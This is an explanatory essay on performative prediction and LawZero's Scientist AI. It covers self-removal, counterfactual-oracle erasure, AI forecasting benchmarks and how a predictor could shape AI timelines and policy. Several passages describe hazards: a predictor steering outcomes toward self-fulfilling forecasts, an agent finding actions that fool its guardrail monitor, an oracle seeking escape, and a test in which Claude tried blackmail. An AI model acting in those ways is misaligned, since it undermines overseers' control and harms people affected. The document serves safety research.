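# Forecasting AI progress and AI governance when the forecasting system is itself a major cause

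## Why questions about AI's future are hard for a predictor that helps shape it

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, a predictor is a system that takes a question, returns a probability, and does nothing else. Asked whether it will rain in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030, it might return 0.4. Some researchers think a predictor would be much safer to build than an agent, which pursues goals by acting in the world, and could still supply a good part of what people want from advanced AI, such as scientific hypotheses, risk assessments, and forecasts.

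A forecast can change what it forecasts because people read it and act on it. One proposed remedy is to have the predictor answer as if its answers had no effect, or as if it did not exist. This works well for predicting an asteroid's path. It is much less clear that the remedy works for questions about AI, such as when machines will take over AI research or whether a law on AI will pass. A powerful predictor would be part of AI progress, and laboratories and governments would read its answers.

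### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose drivers ask a traffic service at seven in the morning whether the ring road will jam at eight, and the chance of a jam without any forecast is 70%. If the service publishes 70%, enough drivers might take another road to lower the chance to 30%. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Similarly, a performative question is one whose outcome depends on the answer given to it. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. In the paper's credit example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that the applicant is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

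The 70% in the traffic case is the no-answer baseline, the probability of the outcome if the predictor exists but gives no answer to this question. The 30% is the answer to what statisticians call an interventional query: "How likely is Y if the answer released is set to q?" This probability is written P(Y | do(answer = q)), so for the ring road, P(jam | do(answer = 0.7)) = 0.3.

The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks a value that someone sets from outside rather than one that an observer notices. Snow may well be falling on the mornings when the service announces 70%, so a record of those mornings mixes the effect of the snow with the effect of the announcement. The expression do(answer = 0.7) represents setting the announcement to 70% without changing the weather. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats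 deploying a predictive model as an intervention in this sense.

For an asteroid that nobody can deflect, these quantities coincide. The chance of impact is the same whether the predictor announces 1%, announces 90% or stays silent, so leaving the answer's influence out of the calculation costs nothing. (Give humanity a spacecraft that can push the asteroid aside and the question becomes performative after all, since a high announced probability would launch the mission.)

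The economist Oskar Morgenstern drew this distinction between natural and social events in 1928, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). He thought the problem made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if it already allows for the public's reaction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends their reply with tools from machine learning, and finds that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, though the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

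Performativity matters when a prediction changes the outcome substantially, which depends on who reads the prediction and what they can do about it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performativity occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which seems too broad. Grunberg and Modigliani had already set apart private predictions, which nobody acts on and which therefore change nothing, and many published forecasts about people change the outcome too little to matter.

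### The Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a detailed design built around a predictor, from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main elements. The first is the predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to y in context x after updating its prior beliefs on all the training data. The second is the scaffold, the code that determines which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold can use the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a set threshold, the scaffold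 returns a "no prediction" marker instead. The third is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on the effects of the predictor's released answers. This rule covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice among saved versions of it. If engineers later observe an answer's effects, they may record them only as ordinary data for a later training run.

Most of this is still theory. The 2026 paper states what preparing the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that the plan was to train a "scrappy" early version that would probably not meet the conditions of his mathematical guarantees.

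### Why designers worry about a predictor's influence

Consequence-invariant training matters even for a system that only returns numbers, because people act on those numbers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the Scientist AI, describes two dangers. If training rewarded accuracy over the long run, one good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. Even without such a reward, a system may face a question with several possible answers that would each be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and whatever determines which one it gives would then influence events in a way nobody intended. In a talk later that year, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) added that training to minimise errors after deployment would favour biased answers that led engineers to supply more computing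 power.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a toy example, a biased coin, in which this pull can be calculated. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecaster announces a 50% chance of heads. Each percentage point announced above 50 raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a percentage point.

| Announced chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected squared error |
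|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A forecaster who ignores the effect announces 70% and is off by four points. An announcement of 75% is self-consistent because it remains true once made. The squared error, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is lowest at an announcement of about 83%, which is six points too high. Exaggerating reduces the error because it pushes the coin towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Any training process that scored forecasters on what happened after they spoke would favour the one who says 83%, even if nobody had built in a preference for heads.

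Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of doing well. Write θ for a new model, φ for the model now in use, and D(θ) and D(φ) for the data that the world produces under each. The error of θ after deployment is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right measures how well the new model fits the world as it stands, and reducing it is called learning. The bracket measures how much easier or harder the world becomes to predict once the model is in use. Reducing the bracket is steering. Consequence-invariant training is meant to let only the first term shape the predictor.

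If that works, it deals with the motive, but it does not settle which number to publish about the ring road. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the difficulty as a dilemma. An estimator that ignores its own effect risks systematic error, but one that takes the effect into account may acquire an incentive to make its estimates come true.

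### Self-removal, and what LawZero asks instead

Self-removal deliberately takes the first horn of the dilemma. The predictor answers as if its answer, or the predictor itself, did not exist, and the resulting probability is called a self-removed answer. If the traffic service removed only this morning's answer, it would return the no-answer baseline of 70%. Removing the whole service is a larger change, because drivers who had never had it would have other habits and perhaps a competitor's app. In both cases, the calculation leaves out the published number's influence, and with it any gain from choosing a self-fulfilling number.

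Bengio and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that the Scientist AI can make its predictions about a simulated world in which it is absent or has no influence, which would help with election forecasts, for example. They also describe counterfactual queries, which ask for the probability of an event assuming that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for instance because someone deletes it immediately or because a prearranged mitigating action follows. (A related scheme, erasure, actually hides some answers from everyone so that they can be scored against a world they did not influence.) The paper's simpler safeguard, where the question allows it, is to leave any mention of the AI out of the query.

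According to the paper, such queries need not describe the world as it is, but they must be internally consistent and must not contradict the training data outright. This is because a conditional probability is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the condition. If the data rule the condition out, the ratio is zero over zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. A hidden agent could use this freedom to influence events, so the paper requires a single valid probability for each query. A predictor trained on many reports about itself would come close to this problem if told to suppose that it does not exist.

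LawZero's 2026 papers use a different query. Bengio and colleagues now require the predictor to give correct answers to interventional queries, which set the released answer to some value q. Setting it can change the probabilities of future events but must not change those of past ones. Fornasiere and colleagues phrase the query as "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for various values of q. They also call these queries counterfactuals, which can be confusing because the 2025 counterfactual removes the answer's effect, while the 2026 one includes it. In the ring road example, the 2025 query returns 0.7, and the 2026 query with q = 0.7 returns 0.3. The 2026 query is therefore not a form of self-removal, and the scaffold must choose which answer to release, using explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers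 to such queries remains an open problem.

### Four questions about AI

The difference between 0.7 and 0.3 matters most where a predictor has a large hand in the outcome. Four questions about AI's future are plausible candidates:

- Timeline: by when will AI research be automated? Since a predictor returns probabilities, this becomes a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each year.
- Race: will a laboratory that trails its rivals release a model before finishing its safety tests?
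- Regulation: will a given AI law pass?
- Catastrophe: how likely is an AI catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of a powerful system?

Published answers could change all of these. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition makes companies accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and that each company's choice is rational from its own position. If a trailing laboratory reads a forecast that its rivals will probably cut their tests short, it has another reason to cut its own short.

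But the predictor would matter even if it never answered any of the four questions, and its designers intend it to. The 2025 paper lists three main uses for the Scientist AI: speeding up scientific research, blocking dangerous actions by AI agents, and helping to build still more capable AI safely. The first and third could affect the timeline, and the second is meant to make catastrophe less likely. In the interview, Bengio argued that governments hold back from regulating partly because they fear giving other countries an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe way to build capable AI would make regulation much easier. He also thought most companies would adopt a method that gave them safety without loss of capability, which would change the race. These are hopes, and nobody yet knows how much such a system would affect any outcome. But if they come true even in part, a forecast of AI's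 future that ignores the predictor will omit something its designers expect to matter a great deal.

Self-removed answers to these four questions could be wrong, useless, or useful for a narrower purpose. Suppose the self-removed answer to the regulation question is 40%. That is wrong if a reader takes it as the law's chance of passing in a world where legislators have seen the forecast and that chance is really 60%. The same 40% may be correct about the world without the predictor but still useless, if that world differs so much from the real one that the answer can't inform any decision. It may also be useful for a narrower purpose. A legislator may want to know a bill's chances before any forecast has changed a vote, just as a road authority deciding whether to widen the ring road may want to know how often it would jam if no forecast diverted traffic. Which of these applies may differ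 among the four questions, depending on what exactly the predictor leaves out and how much the predictor affects the outcome.

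## How a predictor affects AI progress and AI policy

A predictor could affect AI's future in four ways. People may act on its forecasts, and researchers may use it to speed up AI research. Its risk estimates may determine which actions other AI systems can take, or whether a laboratory releases those systems. Its existence may also change what rivals, investors and legislators do, even if nobody asks it about AI.

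There is some evidence for each channel, but most of it concerns AI in general, such as coding assistants and chatbots, or forecasts made by people. The closest things to a predictor in use today are AI forecasting systems, which typically consist of one or more large language models inside a program that searches for news, splits a question into parts and combines several estimates into one probability. None of these systems was trained the way LawZero proposes, so they are evidence about machine forecasts rather than about the Scientist AI.

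### When people act on forecasts

A forecast can affect AI progress and policy by changing the decisions of people with money or authority. Suppose an investor reads that machines will probably take over AI research by 2029, and funds a data centre she would otherwise have turned down. The extra computing power could bring the date forward. Expectations matter a good deal in this industry because the laboratories' spending comes largely from outside investment rather than revenue (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

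Timelines also affect which projects seem worth starting. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean systems that are capable of taking over the world and that double the speed of science, and his median date for it is 2038. An official who believed a predictor's forecast of 2028 would have a reason to drop the project.

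On short-range questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the test did not detect a difference, which does not show that there is none. Parity came slightly earlier than the central estimate of November 2026 in the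 institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison relies on a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute accepts that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The other weak point is that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, so they can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten that price by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters' median, beat it after a correction for multiple tests. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating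 of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar result from a test on 400 past questions. Only the paper's own method did significantly better overall than a baseline that uses no language model and, on market questions, repeats the crowd's estimate.

Tournaments in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid the problem of the old baseline. In early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots' combined forecasts scored 1.25 points below the professionals' on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20.03 points. But nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

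In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting startup Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Skill on these questions may not carry over to questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as an anomaly for which the usual techniques seem to fail, and claims that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. It gives the example that, in the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the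 past and then adjust slightly, which may work poorly in a field that changes this fast. Some experts instead see the underestimates as a single run of related errors that may not continue.

Long-range questions are also largely untested, because the results take decades to arrive. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement. Success on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that a machine would answer the timeline question accurately.

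A poor forecast can change events if enough people trust it. A forecast that only copies a market price can also change events if it reaches people who never look at markets. Some customers already pay for machine forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a Preseen cofounder as saying that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Toby Shevlane of Mantic, another startup, thinks AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because his customers use it when they trade. Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for the regulation of its sector, and has worked for the British government. This is the most direct evidence that anyone acts on machine forecasts, but it comes from the people selling them, and a sale does not show that a forecast changed a decision.

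No one seems to have published a measurement of how often machine forecasts change the minds of officials or laboratory directors, since tournaments score only accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten, politicians are hard to convince but people in AI safety readily listen to forecasts, so a machine that could forecast AI might influence grants and policy work first.

Language models also influence governments in ways that have little to do with forecasting. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), which draws on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, reports that a British act of Parliament contains text from a language model. Officials also use such models to summarise ministers' briefings. A summary can sway a minister by what it leaves out, but the size of any such effect is unknown, and some parts of government do not centrally track their use of AI. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in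 policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) describes a freedom of information request which revealed that the British defence ministry leaves it to individual staff to verify AI output.

### Has a forecast of AI progress changed policy?

*AI 2027* is a human forecast, written as a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. According to a summary reposted by the forum user Manuel, they drew on trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. A vivid story about a race could encourage one, and they evidently considered this. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny that they want a self-fulfilling prophecy and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

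Readers have argued about whether the scenario influenced Vice President J. D. Vance, who discussed AI with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in 2025. One reader considered it a triumph that a vice president would call a pause in AI development even conceivable. Another thought the scenario had failed, because Vance still seemed to think a pause might harm America in an arms race with China. Vance was relaxed about jobs, and City Journal quotes him saying that technology "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers". Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, which discusses the same interview, urges politicians to do more to prepare. The scenario may have changed how Vance talked about a pause, but it's hard to point to a decision that it changed.

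Influencing governments was never the main aim of Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project. A reply on its blog puts reaching powerful groups "maybe third", after getting the ideas right and explaining them to a wide audience. Kokotajlo has since co-written a policy plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Lawfare reports that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. A low estimate could itself make adoption less likely, since policymakers may be less willing to back a plan when its co-author gives it little chance.

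Officials use human foresight about AI. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes five AI futures that the Government Office for Science developed to help departments make more robust policy. When a department tests a policy against all five, an error in one matters less than an error would if the department relied on a single probability.

### Speeding up AI research

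Through the second channel, a predictor tells researchers which hypotheses are probably true and which experiments will probably work. They choose their experiments accordingly, better AI systems arrive sooner, and those systems help with the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be before AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In the simplified form of their model, three quantities must multiply to more than one:

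(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. The authors put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the last quantity is about 6.5. For the product to exceed one, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

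Almost nobody has measured the middle quantity directly, so the paper estimates it from a survey of Anthropic's engineers. The survey appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published about the model, and the engineers put their speed-up from using Claude at about fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. In another survey, by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is a little over 4% per point.

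Either figure is below 15%, so the loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. But the authors believe that the gain per point is rising, which would make an average since early 2025 too low for today's systems. Other figures from the laboratories, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, point in the same direction:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
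- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- In Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.

None of these figures measures AI's share of research progress. More lines of code may not mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the company spends on AI help rather than what it gets in return.

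A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal. As a rough illustration with the paper's numbers, suppose something outside the loop permanently raises research effort by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 1% too. At 9% a point, this makes AI systems capable enough to add nearly 0.6% more effort, which raises efficiency again, and so on, until the total rise in efficiency is about 2.4%. At a little over 4% a point, the total is about 1.4%. Even at the lower figure, a timeline that left out AI's contribution to AI research would miss a meaningful part of the efficiency gain.

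Bottlenecks could limit the loop. New algorithms may pay off only when developers also have more computing power for training. Capability may depend on data that is hard to get, and the easiest improvements may run out. AI could also become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at broader ones. Ord, too, thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion in capability, though he finds one credible enough to prepare for.

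All these numbers concern AI in general, and mostly systems that write and run code. A pure predictor would not write code, so its effect could be much smaller, but it might help with things that coding assistants do not. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI's "lack of taste", or poor judgement about what is worth trying, as one reason why human labour could remain a bottleneck. A good predictor of experimental results would supply some of that judgement. It would also save computing power on experiments, which by one estimate in their paper took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the other 10%.

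Nobody seems to have measured how much faster a laboratory works with a predictor and no other AI help. The closest evidence is probably Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, because choosing between research options means predicting which will turn out better. Evidence on whether AI has research taste is mixed. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

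In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that software could turn a predictor into an agent by querying it for actions that would probably achieve a user's goal safely, and then taking those actions. LawZero plans to build such an agent after the guardrail. The agent could write and run code, and the figures for coding systems would then be a better guide to its effect.

### Controlling what other AI systems do

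Through the third channel, a prediction can take effect without anyone reading it. The scaffold can apply its guardrail check to another AI agent's proposed actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and block those that are too likely to cause harm. Laboratories can use a similar estimate for a whole model, and delay releasing it if doing so is too likely to cause serious harm. People make this decision, though, and commercial pressure may lead them to release the model despite a high estimate.

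The guardrail could affect two of the four standing questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory's agents propose 100,000 actions a day, ten of which would do serious harm. The guardrail blocks nine of the ten, but it also mistakenly blocks 1% of the harmless actions, or about 1,000. This makes catastrophe less likely and slightly slows the agents' ordinary work, including AI research. A stricter threshold might catch the tenth harmful action but block several thousand more harmless ones. The people who set the threshold would therefore influence the chance of catastrophe and, to a smaller extent, the timeline.

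The nine-in-ten figure may not last. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly judges safe, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He proposes that the predictor also estimate how far to trust each of its probabilities, so that the system can reject a question when the answer is unreliable. But a clever agent would look for the cases in which the predictor is wrong, so this helps only if the predictor recognises those cases.

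Bengio says that AI companies already run monitors around their agents, and he presents the predictor as a way to improve those monitors. This makes it realistic that companies would use a predictor this way, but it isn't evidence that doing so would reduce harm. There appear to be no published figures on how many harmful actions a Scientist AI-type predictor blocks in real use. There is also no public case of a laboratory cancelling a release because of such a predictor's estimate.

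### Changing other people's plans by existing

Once people know that a powerful predictor exists, rivals may try to match it, investors may fund similar projects, and legislators may try to restrict it. The evidence for this comes from AI systems in general rather than predictors specifically. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports on a bill by Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi that would bar the US government from using Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek. Around the same time, Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their app stores. Cunningham and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview prompted policy reactions from the Trump administration, which had earlier left the industry largely alone.

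An AI system's behavior in tests can also get legislators' attention. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a 2025 House hearing on competition with China in which one member asked about a test where Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Krishnamoorthi opened the same hearing with a clip from *The Matrix*. A predictor's probabilities would have to compete with such material for attention.

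We can learn more about a predictor from some of these reactions than from others. DeepSeek is a Chinese product that people use to write, code and chat, and the bill's sponsors were worried about China in particular. A system that only returned probabilities might attract much less attention, or more if governments thought it gave a rival a strategic advantage. Preseen's cofounder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better forecasting systems. That is one person's worry, but a government that shared it might start building its own predictor.

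A predictor's existence can also provoke opposition. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People were reacting to data centres more than to any one AI system, but their resistance could still slow AI down. So it isn't obvious in advance whether a powerful predictor's existence would bring forward the automation of AI research by attracting money or delay it by provoking protest and new laws. No study seems to have separated the effect of a system's existence from the effects of its use, which would be hard because people usually learn what a system can do by watching others use it.

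### Which questions are most exposed

For each channel, the table ranks the four standing questions by how much the channel could change their outcomes, with 1 for the largest change. The ranks are judgements based on the mechanisms and evidence above, since no measurements exist to settle them. They can't be compared across columns, so a 1 in one column may mean a smaller effect than a 2 in another.

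| Question | Acting on forecasts | Faster research | Controlling other AI systems | Existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Regulation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Catastrophe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Forecasts can most readily affect whether laboratories race, because a handful of executives decide whether to cut a laboratory's safety tests short, and they can change their minds in a day. Legislators are also few, but a law has to get through many stages, and *AI 2027* suggests that even a widely discussed forecast may have little visible effect on policy. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on how many different people respond to a warning, and whether they respond well. Forecasts affect the timeline least readily, because they do so mostly through investment, and new data centres and chips take years to build.

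Faster research affects the timeline most directly and the risk of catastrophe second. Cunningham and colleagues note that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. A laboratory that falls behind faster is also under more pressure to skip its tests. Faster research affects regulation least directly, because legislators respond to what AI does in the world rather than to how fast a laboratory works.

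The third channel, the guardrail, affects the catastrophe question most because its purpose is to prevent serious harm. The race question is second, since if a laboratory let a predictor decide on releases, those decisions would in practice determine the answer. Blocked actions could slow research agents and so delay the timeline slightly, but they would have little effect on whether a law passes.

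The last column is the least certain. The race question comes first because a trailing laboratory is by definition reacting to somebody else's system, although the best-documented reactions are those of legislators. More funding could shorten the timeline, while opposition could lengthen it. Catastrophe comes last because a predictor that nobody used could make one more or less likely only by changing the race, the law or the pace of research.

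## What it means to leave the predictor out

A forecast of AI's future "without the predictor" could describe several worlds. If someone withholds one forecast, the predictor still helps researchers choose their experiments. If the predictor's owner switches it off, rival laboratories may still try to match it because they know it exists. If no such system exists anywhere, people may be trying to build one.

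### Four removals

The table lists four ways to leave the predictor out, from weakest to strongest. The differences between them are easiest to see on one question from the timeline series: will AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2032?

| Removal | What it takes away | What can still affect the date |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer | Reactions to this one forecast | The predictor's other forecasts, its help with research, its work as a guardrail |
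| Unused system | Everything this predictor does | Reactions to its existence, and all other AI systems |
| No comparable system | Every predictor of similar power, and the rivalry over them | Coding agents, chatbots, human forecasters |
| No powerful AI | Every AI system that could do researchers' work | People working with weak tools |

Hiding the answer is the smallest change, and it gives the no-answer baseline. This baseline matches what will happen only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this property forecast-invariance and writes it as P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where F is the forecast and A is whatever the question takes as given. The asteroid that nobody can deflect has this property, but the 2032 question does not if investors and laboratory directors read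 the answer and act on it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer of this kind describes the wrong world. Someone who has read a forecast is not in the world where she never learns it, and she knew when she asked that she would read it. This is a good objection to using the baseline to predict what will happen. It is weaker against someone who wants the baseline for its own sake, such as a legislator who asks how a bill stood before any forecast changed a vote.

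A scenario in which the system is never used is harder to specify. The laboratory would still have the computing power and staff that the predictor would have occupied. If it used them for coding agents, AI research might go almost as fast as it would with the predictor, or faster, but if it used them for something unrelated to AI, the date would probably be later. The phrase "suppose this system is never used" doesn't specify how the laboratory would use these resources, so two accurate predictors could return different numbers for 2032.

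Supposing that no comparable system exists creates another problem, which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, 2023) describes as a vacuum. ("Oracle" is an older name for an AI system that only answers questions.) People who want an answer and have no oracle will try to build one. A predictor told to suppose that it doesn't exist may therefore predict that someone builds a replacement and consults it. The predictor must then work out what the replacement would answer, but the replacement faces the same problem, and so on. Supposing that nobody can build an oracle ends the regress, but such a world would be very unlike ours.

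Hudson and Treutlein suggest having the predictor imagine a world where a simple stand-in replaces it and returns a fixed set of probabilities. The predictor would then forecast 2032 as if everyone had read, say, 50%. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but the result depends on which number the stand-in returns.

There is also no clear line between a comparable system and a weaker one. Hudson and Treutlein note that capabilities form a spectrum, and that people can produce self-fulfilling prophecies without any machine, as they do in an asset bubble. The line matters even more for questions about AI, because today's AI forecasting systems run on language models, and models of the same kind write much of the laboratories' code. Assuming that no comparable system exists therefore comes close to assuming that no powerful AI exists, since removing every model that could serve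 as a predictor would also remove most of the AI that now speeds up research.

The timeline question contradicts itself if we assume that powerful AI never exists. A system that can take over AI research is a powerful AI, so the probability of automating AI research is zero in 2032 or any other year, whatever the real state of the field. Someone could limit the assumption to a period, such as no powerful AI before 2030, but the answer would then mostly measure how fast people could build it from scratch starting in 2030, which is a different question.

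The same supposition also removes the subject matter of the other standing questions. There can be no catastrophe caused by powerful AI, and laboratories have no dangerous systems to race with. Legislators could still pass a law, but they would be debating a machine that nobody had built. If "powerful" covers models that people already use, the supposition contradicts the training data, so it is not a valid query for the Scientist AI.

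### Hiding answers at random

Of the four removals, only the hidden answer comes with a worked-out training procedure. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their design the counterfactual oracle. They deliberately assume the worst about it: the oracle is superintelligent, it gets its highest reward by escaping from the computer that confines it, and at least one possible answer would lead people to let it out. The procedure, also called erasure, has four steps:

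1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it produced.

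The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the draw hid the answer and 0 if it did not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 or 0 and its expected value is simply a probability.

The oracle can be rewarded only for hidden answers, so it does best by giving the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In that case, its choice of o can't affect F, because nobody knows what o was. The oracle also gains nothing by tricking its readers, since its reward is already set at zero by the time they see the answer. The answers people do read are still useful, because the oracle must answer before the draw and so gives the same answer whether or not it will be read.

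Because a lottery decides which questions go unanswered, people also learn nothing from a missing answer. Without the lottery, if a trusted predictor answered every timeline question except the one about 2032, people might take its silence as a bad sign and act on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's answer stayed hidden, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If investors and customers saw the answer, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people saw the oracle predict 6, it made 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from hidden answers. Its error fell to zero on those answers but not on the ones people saw. This was expected, because the network had learned to predict profits in a world where nobody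 saw its predictions.

A predictor doesn't need a reward for this to work. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a system that predicts the next observation in a series. Whenever someone erases a prediction, a special marker enters the series. The system makes each prediction as if the marker had just appeared. Armstrong reads the result as what would have happened "had we not seen" the prediction. This version is closer to the Scientist AI, which learns without rewards for outcomes. People can also estimate the predictor's influence by comparing the predictions made with and without the marker.

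However, erasure leaves most of the predictor's influence in place. While the 2032 forecast is hidden, the predictor still advises researchers and blocks other systems' actions. It may also publish forecasts for 2031 and 2033. A reader who sees 30% for 2031 and 36% for 2033 can tell that the hidden figure lies between them, so hiding it achieves little.

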